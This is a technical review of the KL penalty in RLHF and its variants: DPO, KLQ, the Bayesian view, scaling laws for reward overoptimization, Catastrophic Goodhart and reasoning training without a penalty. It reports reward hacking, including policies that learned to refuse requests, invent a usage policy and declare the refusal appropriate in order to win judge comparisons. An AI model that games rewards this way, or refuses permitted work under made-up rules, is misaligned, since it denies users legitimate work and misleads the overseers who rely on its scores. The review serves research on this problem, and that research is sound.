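Suppose every response has two tokens. The reference model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. The second token is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. The reference model produces a good second token 10% of the time after A and 80% of the time after B. Let β be 0.5.

A good ending then has a desirability of exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and a bad one has a desirability of 1. Working backward,

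z(A) = 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64

z(B) = 0.8 × 7.39 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.11

z(start) = 0.9 × 1.64 + 0.1 × 6.11 = 2.09

The optimal probability of B is 0.1 × 6.11/2.09 = 0.29, and the same rule gives the second token.

| Probability | Reference | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with B | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Good ending after A | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Good ending after B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Good ending overall | 0.17 | 0.60 |

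The divergence from the reference is 0.47 nats, and about 30% of it comes from the first token. The policy's expected reward minus the penalty is 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.37, which equals β log z(start).

A remains the usual first token, even though the reference reaches a good ending eight times as often after B. This is possible because the policy also controls the second token, so it can start with A and then make a good ending more likely. Every good response becomes 3.54 times as likely as it was under the reference, whichever token it starts with.

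If a user or a software tool supplied the second token, the policy could change only the first. The optimal policy would then choose B 31% of the time, and 32% of the endings would be good. The linear equation would still give 60%, which is the same mistake as assuming good wind in Todorov's controller. The correspondence therefore holds for a single response, but it would need changes to hold for an agent that exchanges messages with people or uses tools with unpredictable results.

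### Recovering the reward from the policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that never has to compute Z. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π⋆(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt. The log ratio of a policy to the reference thus reveals the reward for which that policy is optimal, apart from a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. In the usual preference model, the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the terms with Z cancel. If the labeler picked y₊ over y₋, the log odds of that choice are

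β log [ π(y₊|x) / ρ(y₊|x) ] − β log [ π(y₋|x) / ρ(y₋|x) ]

DPO adjusts π to maximize the probability of the labelers' choices under this formula. The loss is the one Stiennon and colleagues used to fit a reward model, with the scaled log ratio in place of the score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint is still implicit, because the reference model appears in the loss.

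In the two-token example, the optimal policy makes good responses 3.54 times as likely as the reference does and bad ones 0.48 times as likely. Multiplying the logarithms of these ratios by β gives implied rewards of 0.63 and −0.37. The true rewards are 1 and 0, so both implied rewards are too low by the same amount, β log Z = 0.37, and their difference is correct.

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports tests in which DPO, with almost no tuning, did as well as or better than existing methods, including PPO. DPO made preference training accessible to developers who could not easily run PPO.

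The derivation assumes enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response, but real datasets contain very few of the possible responses. The loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can decrease even when both responses in a comparison become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the comparisons may contain little information about them.

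β can also lose its grip. If labelers prefer y₊ in 73% of many comparisons with y₋, the loss is lowest when the difference in implied rewards is 1. If the dataset contains only one comparison of the two, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever the value of β. A reward model can become overconfident in the same way, but in ordinary RLHF the explicit penalty still limits how far the policy goes to raise its score.

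### Soft values for single tokens

The same relation holds token by token. Define the soft value of a text as V(s) = β log z(s), the highest attainable reward from that point on, net of KL penalties. Under the optimal policy,

β log [ π⋆(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ] = V(sa) − V(s)

so the scaled log ratio of a token is the amount by which it raises the soft value. In the example, V is 0.37 at the start, 0.25 after A and 0.91 after B. Starting with B adds 0.54 and a good ending then adds 0.09. Starting with A subtracts 0.12 and a good ending then adds 0.75. Both paths add up to 0.63, the implied reward of a good response in DPO. Todorov had found the same pattern in costs, where the total along any path to a zero-cost goal equals the cost-to-go at the start.

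Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, build a training method, KLQ, on this relation. It represents the value of adding token a to text s as

Q(s, a) = β log [ π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ] + V(s)

where π is the language model and V comes from an extra output of the same network. The model writes responses, and training moves Q toward estimates of how well each token worked out. There is no separate loss for the policy. It improves because it is part of Q.

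This form solves a problem in Jaques and colleagues' 2017 work. They initialized their G-learning network with the pretrained weights, which effectively counted the reference model's probabilities twice. In KLQ, the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every log ratio starts at zero and the first responses follow the reference distribution.

Brown and colleagues also prove that KLQ's idealized updates match those of a modified PPO with two KL penalties, one against the reference policy and one against the previous policy. The second penalty's strength depends on how far KLQ moves its value estimates in each update, and is zero at the setting used in all the experiments.

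The experiments trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and to write single replies in a dialogue. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar divergences, and Brown and colleagues attribute most of the differences to noise. GPT-4o mini, as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty coefficient. But it compared responses to only 32 prompts per dataset, in both orders, so this is weak evidence that KLQ's responses are better. The experiments are stronger evidence that the soft-value approach works about as well as PPO, even with settings that others had tuned for PPO.

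Token-level methods can have different optima. Some reweight tokens by the ordinary expected reward, which is calculated as if the reference model writes the rest of the response. In the example, the ordinary values are 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B, so such a method raises the probability of B to 0.31 instead of 0.29. This is slightly too high because the ordinary values don't account for how much the policy can still improve the endings after A. Zhang shows that the two kinds of target agree only under a special condition on the normalizers, and that using optimal soft values restores the response-level optimum.

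Zhang handles the normalizer differently from DPO. For the optimal policy, the reward minus the scaled log ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. One can therefore treat this difference as an unknown constant and train the policy so that it varies as little as possible across responses. This requires several responses to each prompt at the response level, but at the token level the constant is given by a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, so one response is enough. The reference is the version of the policy that generated the data rather than a fixed model.

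### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply the Bayesian interpretation of control problems to language models. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, because maximizing the objective minimizes the policy's divergence from the posterior.

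In the two-token example, the evidence is a judge's approval. The judge approves every good response and exp(−2), or 13.5%, of bad ones. Learning that the judge approved a response raises the probability that it is good from 0.17 to 0.60, which is also the probability of a good response under the optimal policy.

Lowering β strengthens the evidence. Halving it squares the likelihood, as if two judges had independently approved the response. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the likelihood is the 50th power of what it would be at β = 1, which is like counting the same score 50 times. That is hard to justify as an update of beliefs, because repeating the reward model's score does not average out its errors. The Bayesian reading explains the form of the optimal policy but not the values of β that developers use, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little help in choosing them. They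 also could not explain why reward grows with the square root of the divergence, although the reweighting formula gives this law if scores are normally distributed.

Korbak and colleagues argue for the penalty mainly because it prevents what they call distribution collapse. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several if they tie. They stress that better exploration would not help, since this policy is the optimum. A perfect reward would not help either, because they think a language model should produce varied text even if one text is best. In their view, the mistake is treating the model as a policy, meant to pick the best action, rather than as a generative model, meant to represent a whole distribution.

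The evidence cited for collapse is a loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarization, storytelling, dialogue and code generation. These cases show that collapse happens in practice, but they do not isolate its cause. The rewards were imperfect, so the text with the highest reward was often bad, and a better reward might have prevented much of the damage.

Korbak and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning without a divergence term tends to degenerate. Generative distributional control, which minimizes the divergence of the target from the policy instead of the reverse, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets results comparable to RLHF's. They conclude that RLHF works because it matches a distribution.

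This view is useful in practice because it separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Suppose a chatbot must never curse but should otherwise behave as before. The target is the reference model with all cursing responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. A developer can sample from this target without training, by discarding responses that contain curses and drawing again. If these samples are disappointing, the target was wrong, and if a trained model does worse than they do, the training was at fault.

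### Conditioning a predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) see a possible safety benefit in the Bayesian result. They suggest that a pretrained language model may be best understood as a predictor of the world, or at least of the text the world produces. A prompt adds an observation for the model to condition on. For example, given the opening of a research report, the model predicts how a report with that opening would continue.

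Because prediction is such a simple objective, they think it is the easiest known case of inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the objective it was trained on. They therefore consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

Reinforcement learning could undermine this by turning the predictor into an agent that pursues reward. But if the trained model is the reference model updated on evidence, it is still a predictor. It generates what the reference model would predict given that evidence, rather than searching for whatever earns the most reward. Hubinger and colleagues therefore list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty among the ways to condition a model, though they are less sure that the predictive view applies to RLHF than to other techniques.

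Even if the view is right, developers need to know what they have conditioned on. A reward for pictures that contain a cat corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for pictures that people find beautiful could correspond to a more beautiful world, to the tastes of the particular raters, or to an artist who wants to flatter them. A reward for helpfulness might select text by a helpful assistant or by one pretending to be helpful.

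The evidence also concerns observations rather than facts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, one can condition on a vault camera showing a diamond, but a thief may have put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a reward for answers that look correct to labelers conditions on the answers looking correct, not on their being correct. The model might also predict the output of other AI systems, including malign ones, a danger that Hubinger and colleagues consider potentially fatal.

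The mathematics is also narrower than the safety claim. It describes the probabilities of responses to the training prompts, and a network could match those probabilities without working internally as a predictor. It also does not determine responses to other kinds of prompts. InstructGPT's lost abilities show that a model's responses to those prompts can change while its penalty stays small.

### Should a model keep its variety?

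Other alignment researchers disputed the claim that collapse is bad in itself. They argued that if the reward really measures what people want, the model should give the answer that looks best given what it knows, so its policy should have very low entropy. For example, someone who asks for the shortest route through a maze does not want a random choice among the ten shortest.

Sometimes people want variety, as when they ask for ten story ideas. The critics would build this into the reward by valuing each new idea less the more it resembles the previous ones. They see staying close to web text as a roundabout way to get different ideas, and one that gives the web's distribution more authority than it deserves. On this view, the KL penalty is a useful shortcut that mainly keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough that the reward model can be kept accurate. Many other methods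 could do the same while policies move only a short way from the reference. PPO's clipping, for example, already limits how fast the policy changes.

Korbak and colleagues partly anticipate the point about single best answers. They grant that a user may want only one summary of a document, but note that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. This is a good reason to keep a distribution while the model works out its answer, but it does not show that the final answer should be random.

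Another defense of the penalty is that no reward is perfect. Human text contains much knowledge and sensible reasoning, and a reward model that only has to adjust this distribution has an easier task than one that must recognize good text among all possible strings. A Bayesian would not discard the prior because of one fallible piece of evidence. This defense is persuasive, but it justifies the penalty as protection against errors in the reward, which is close to the critics' own view.

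Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the model is for. Staying close to the original distribution is part of the task if the model is meant to predict or to report what people know, but that distribution is only a starting point if the model is meant to make decisions and act.

### How close training gets to the optimum

All of these arguments concern π⋆, and real training may end somewhere else. The gap is easiest to study with binary rewards, where a checker marks each response as valid or invalid. If the reference gives valid responses a fraction A of the time, the optimal policy gives them a fraction

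A exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A exp(1/β) )

of the time. The two-token example is a case with A = 0.17. Dymetman uses this formula to argue that β is a poor setting to choose directly. A target of 90% valid responses requires β = 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β therefore sets different goals for different reference models. The divergence can never exceed −log A at the optimum, which is 1.77 nats in the example, however small β becomes.

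Tan and Hong (2025) show in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that if every policy during training is an exponential reweighting of the reference, the current policy's divergence from the optimum depends only on its accuracy and the target accuracy. In the two-token example, such a policy with 40% good endings is 0.08 nats from the optimum.

Accuracy alone is much less informative if training takes another path. In the example, a policy could reach 60% good endings by choosing B 72% of the time and keeping the reference's probabilities for the second token. It would match the optimal policy's accuracy, but its divergence from the reference would be 1.09 nats instead of 0.47. Its expected reward minus the penalty would be 0.06, below the reference's 0.17.

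Dymetman gives two reasons why training may miss the optimum. The network may be unable to represent it, or gradient-based training may fail to find the best policy the network can represent. He tests this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The reference model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The policy is deliberately limited so that it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third.

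| β | Most frequent sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

There are nine valid sequences. For small β, the ideal policy would keep them all in their original proportions, and about 49% of its output would consist of the six sequences that contain more than one distinct token. The limited policy cannot do this, but it can match the last token to the first by always repeating the previous token, which produces only 000, 111 and 222.

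The limited policy can represent a mixture of the three sequences, which is just as valid as 000 alone and closer to the reference. The mixture therefore has a higher objective at every β, so this limitation does not explain the collapse to one sequence. The collapse at small β looks instead like a failure of gradient ascent. Dymetman also reports that training collapses at small β when the policy can look back at the first token and could represent the ideal solution. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β substantially reduces the collapse.

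Other policies within the same limits come much closer to the ideal distribution but are less accurate. The one that best covers the valid sequences, as measured by the divergence of the ideal distribution from the policy, produces valid sequences only 39% of the time. For a limited network, keeping the reference's variety can conflict with satisfying the checker, and a small β gives more weight to satisfying the checker.

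Large models show a similar loss of variety. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on automatically checked answers made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than before training. Some of this training used no KL penalty, in which case the reweighted reference is not the optimum. Lambert shows a run without the penalty (β = 0), in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about a million responses. Its reward kept rising, while its divergence from the reference rose for a time and then fluctuated.

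## Does the penalty prevent exploitation of the reward model?

The InstructGPT paper gives one reason for the KL penalty, to limit overoptimization of the reward model, and this is still the usual one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, justifies the penalty by the risk that a policy will exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends letting the policy move far enough from the reference to improve its behavior, but not so far that the reward model becomes unreliable.

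### From a cost to a budget

A reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, which usually comes from the reference policy or from policies close to it. A policy that has to stay close to the reference can seldom produce text that the reference almost never produces, so it can seldom exploit the reward model's large errors on such text. This protection works even if nobody knows the errors in advance.

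Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a precise version. Let h(y) be the size of the reward model's error on response y. For every positive number λ,

E[h] ≤ ( KL(π, ρ) + log E_ρ[ exp(λh) ] ) / λ

where E averages over the policy's responses and E_ρ over the reference's. The last term depends only on the reference, so for a given λ the limit can rise during training only if the divergence does. The inequality follows from the formula for the best attainable value under a KL penalty, with the error in place of the reward and 1/λ in place of β.

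If the reward model's errors on the reference's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the same reasoning shows that they can inflate a policy's average score by at most 0.5√(2 KL). This bound is 1 point at a KL of 2 nats, 2 points at 8 nats and 4 points at 32 nats.

True improvement has a limit of the same form, so a tighter limit on divergence reduces both the possible harm and the possible benefit. If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score under the optimal policy is error, no matter how small the divergence is.

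This argument changes the role of the divergence. Todorov included it in the quantity to be minimized because pushing a system harder took more effort. But a language model's divergence from its reference matters only because it lets errors grow, so it makes more sense to maximize the reward subject to a limit, KL(π, ρ) ≤ K. As Wang and colleagues note, the penalized objective is the Lagrangian form of this problem, with β as the multiplier that keeps the policy within the limit. Peters and colleagues had set such a limit for each policy update, and Ziegler and colleagues had adjusted β to reach a target divergence.

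A KL budget that looks small can still allow a lot of exploitation. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's responses is of a kind that the reward model overrates. A policy with a budget of 1 nat can produce that kind of response almost 10% of the time. With 6.2 nats, which is close to the lower of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets, it can do so half the time.

### A gold reward model in place of people

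Stiennon and colleagues had seen summaries improve and then get worse as policies moved away from the reference, but human ratings were too expensive for them to map the effect in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter one, and defined its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. After training smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and keeping the rest for testing, they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

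Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters and started from supervised training on InstructGPT's demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized them either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gain in gold score as

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

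reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

with different constants a and b for the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several on the data. They had seen best-of-n results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, when they settled on the first formula, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The second formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

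In the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. For example, if the score peaks at 20 nats, the gain is gone at about 148 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

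Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all these runs. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's coefficient. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, since the penalized optimum has the highest proxy score attainable at its divergence. But the gold score did not rise with it.

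Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits each update, which indirectly slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. The researchers did not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. They mostly worked in one setting, although results on a question-answering task looked similar. The gold model may share errors with the proxies, and the experiment leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people really want.

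The result is compatible with the budget argument, which concerns how far a policy moves, not what stops it. But the result weakens the case for using a penalty rather than ending the run at the same divergence. With either method, developers need evidence of where the peak is, and the proxy score can't provide it because it keeps rising.

### Later tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, even without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not eliminate overoptimization.

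Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with language models as judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judge gave a score directly, policies showed the familiar pattern of rising training reward and falling gold reward. Liu and colleagues normally trained without a KL penalty because they had not found that it improved performance.

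Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring did very well with the gold judge by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. Using this strategy, a model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the default judge. Gao and colleagues had excluded such manipulation from their conclusions because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and had warned that their formulas might fail once it appeared. Because the strategy fooled the gold judge, the gold score would not have shown when to stop training.

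One result suggests that how developers apply the penalty can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains in stages and makes the current policy the new reference after each stage. If every stage reaches its optimum, stage i should end at the same policy as training with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. In practice, resetting the reference worked better than lowering β from the start or lowering it on this schedule. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate, while a weaker penalty against the original reference lets the policy move away from that region. Two runs with the same theoretical optimum can therefore differ in true reward, which suggests that the penalty does more than determine when training stops.

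### How large a budget the labels support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the budget should depend on the number of human comparisons. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is then at most

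σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root law from before. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. Choosing the best of n normal draws gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 log n), so the benefit of more labels grows very slowly.

A larger budget helps only until K reaches about log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit set by the labels is 8.7 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only 0.7 nats.

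Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward achievable with each proxy. This maximum grew in line with the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels contained no noise. The exact shape is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992).

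However, they selected or reweighted responses from a pool of 8,192 per prompt rather than training policies. Best-of-n selection from such a pool can reach a KL divergence of only about 8 nats. Gao and colleagues confirmed that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, since it also changes the policy in ways that do not affect the reward. A KL budget calculated for selection would therefore probably stop PPO much too early.

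### When a tiny divergence is enough

The inequality from Wang and colleagues is useful only if the reference average of exp(λh) is finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where it is infinite. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error.

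Whether the penalty prevents exploitation depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the policy raises the probability of an error of at least x to 10/x. This adds at least 10 to the expected proxy reward, however large x is. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for a heavy-tailed reference, where the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and for a light-tailed one, where that probability is exp(−x).

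| Size of error x | Policy's probability of such an error | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average proxy reward by exploiting larger and larger errors, even as it does so less and less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can have an arbitrarily large expected proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference cannot have a much higher average utility. In the earlier formula for the best attainable value, β log Z, the average Z is infinite for every β, so no penalty coefficient is large enough to rule out these policies.

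If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, the optimal policy's true utility rises without limit as β falls toward zero, provided that true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper bound. The developer then does best with a weak penalty, because optimizing the proxy also selects for higher true utility.

Kwa and colleagues find the same weakness when, instead of using a KL penalty, they keep only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors again bring the average true utility back to the reference's level, under slightly stronger conditions. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, the average true utility grows without limit.

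They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model, Starling's scores were close to a normal distribution. On random strings of tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. Random strings are weaker evidence about training, because a policy rarely produces anything like them when training starts.

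Sampling can miss very rare errors, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so unlikely under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could get far more reward for the same divergence by ordinary means.

So these reward models seem safe from the catastrophic case, though light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. A reward with an upper limit also rules out the catastrophic case. Even with heavy tails, the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them. However, the good case requires independence, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They conclude that RLHF's success so far "cannot be explained solely by the KL regularization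 in its objective".

The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the gold score can only rise with the proxy score, though more slowly. So the fall must come either from unusual error distributions or from errors that depend on the response. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest that this kind of dependence is the more likely cause, although they tested different reward models.

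### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics problems, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. This setup has no learned reward model to exploit, and several groups have dropped the KL penalty.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives a different reason for doing so. It describes the penalty in RLHF as a way to align a model's behavior without moving far from the initial model. It argues that this restriction is unnecessary when training a model to write long chains of reasoning, because such training is meant to change the model's output a great deal. *DAPO* used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one to avoid the exploitation common with reward models, and later added a penalty for excessive length.

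Without a KL penalty, DAPO raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B from almost 0 to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base reached 47% with twice as many training steps. DAPO started from GRPO, a variant of PPO that judges each response relative to others for the same prompt, which scored 30%. The paper reports the score after adding each technique, but does not list removing the penalty as one of these steps. Training can therefore succeed without a KL penalty, but these results don't show whether removing it helped.

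In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary PPO without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They left out multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their program could not check reliably, and argued that such a simple reward cannot be exploited. Training was stable for models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest did better than DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024 and two other tests, with a tenth of the training steps.

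The budget argument can explain these results. If the reward is about as accurate far from the reference as near it, staying near the reference does not make the reward more reliable. But the penalty's other purposes do not depend on a reward model. Dymetman points out that without the penalty, the objective does not include the base model at all. This can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that training does not exercise, which a mathematics test would not reveal.

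A KL term can also affect training stability, which is a separate matter from exploitation. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. The models were trained from scratch and had no pretrained reference, so this term penalized divergence from the policy that had just generated the data. It let the learner reuse each batch several times without moving too far from that policy. Hu and colleagues updated their policy only once per batch, which may be partly why they could do without such a term.

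*UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty when training models for very long reasoning. By 2026 the practice had spread beyond tasks with checkable answers, as Liu et al. and Wang et al. both omitted the penalty while training against learned rewards. Some reasoning work still uses the penalty, such as *Target Policy Optimization*, which kept it with a small coefficient of 0.001 in its experiments on school mathematics problems.

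### Learned rewards without a reference

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models on a learned reward with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, so there was no reference policy. They trained models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o mini to compare the results with human-written summaries.

With a KL penalty and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, well-behaved runs of the smaller model won about 50 to 55% of comparisons, while the supervised model won 30 to 35%. At the same learning rate, the entropy bonus led to overoptimization whatever its coefficient. With the bonus and a learning rate ten times lower, the smaller model won about 50%. It did equally well without the bonus, so the improvement came from the slower learning.

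Without the KL penalty, the larger model never beat the supervised model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, while training with the penalty worked at a rate 20 times higher. Reducing PPO's clip range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 did not help. The entropy bonus rose in the runs that overoptimized and fell in those that went well, which suggests that the bonus made the problem worse. Ziegler and colleagues' few samples from 2019 were already weak evidence that entropy alone cannot keep text readable.

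Çağatan and Akgün explain the penalty's success by its effect on individual responses. A response that is very unlikely under the reference loses much of its reward, so training does little to make it more common. But the coefficient needed careful tuning for each model. Two of their runs differed only in the coefficient, and one did well while the other overoptimized.

These failures seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty is no better than stopping early. The difference may be partly due to when each run ended, since a penalized policy tends to settle near the reference, while an unpenalized one keeps moving until training stops. But stopping time can't fully explain the difference, because the two model sizes ended at almost the same divergence when trained with the entropy bonus, and only the larger one had collapsed. A divergence that is safe for one model may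 be too large for another, even on the same task.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a relative of DPO, performs well without a reference model. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün show that it can be derived from the same maximum-entropy objective that failed in their experiments. They suggest that the fixed data, and a margin by which the preferred response must outscore the other, partly make up for the missing reference.

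### A last-resort hedge

Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". It limits the damage a faulty reward can do by limiting how far the policy moves, but "it does not repair the proxy itself", so the policy is still trained to maximize the wrong reward. They would rather correct the reward, and they cite DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero as evidence that training can succeed without the penalty. But both used checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about learned rewards.

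Their own method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the learned one. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the true reward. In practice it adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives, which keeps the policy from concentrating on a single response.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters against a small reward model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The results are averages over five runs, measured where the gold reward was highest:

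| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL from the initial policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The last three methods peaked at nearly the same divergence and proxy reward, but the gold reward of the best was almost twice that of the worst. Divergence alone is therefore a poor measure of how good a policy is, and changing the reward can improve a policy in ways that limiting divergence cannot. But attempts to repair the reward can also make results worse, since averaging several reward models did worse than plain PPO in the table.

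The training loss contained no KL penalty, so the experiment does not show that correcting the reward is better than penalizing divergence, or that a penalty would add nothing to the correction. Wang and colleagues also still use the KL divergence from the initial policy to judge how far to trust the reward. In their best-performing version, the assumed distance between the true and learned rewards grows with that divergence.

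The strongest reason to keep the penalty is that it doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the reward. Corrections to the reward depend on assumptions about its errors, and Liu and colleagues' policies found a trick that worked even though the judges' instructions included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. A penalty at least discourages any strategy that the reference would almost never use. But it also discourages good responses that the reference rarely gives, and it does little about errors that favor ordinary text, such as those behind the copied summaries of 2019.

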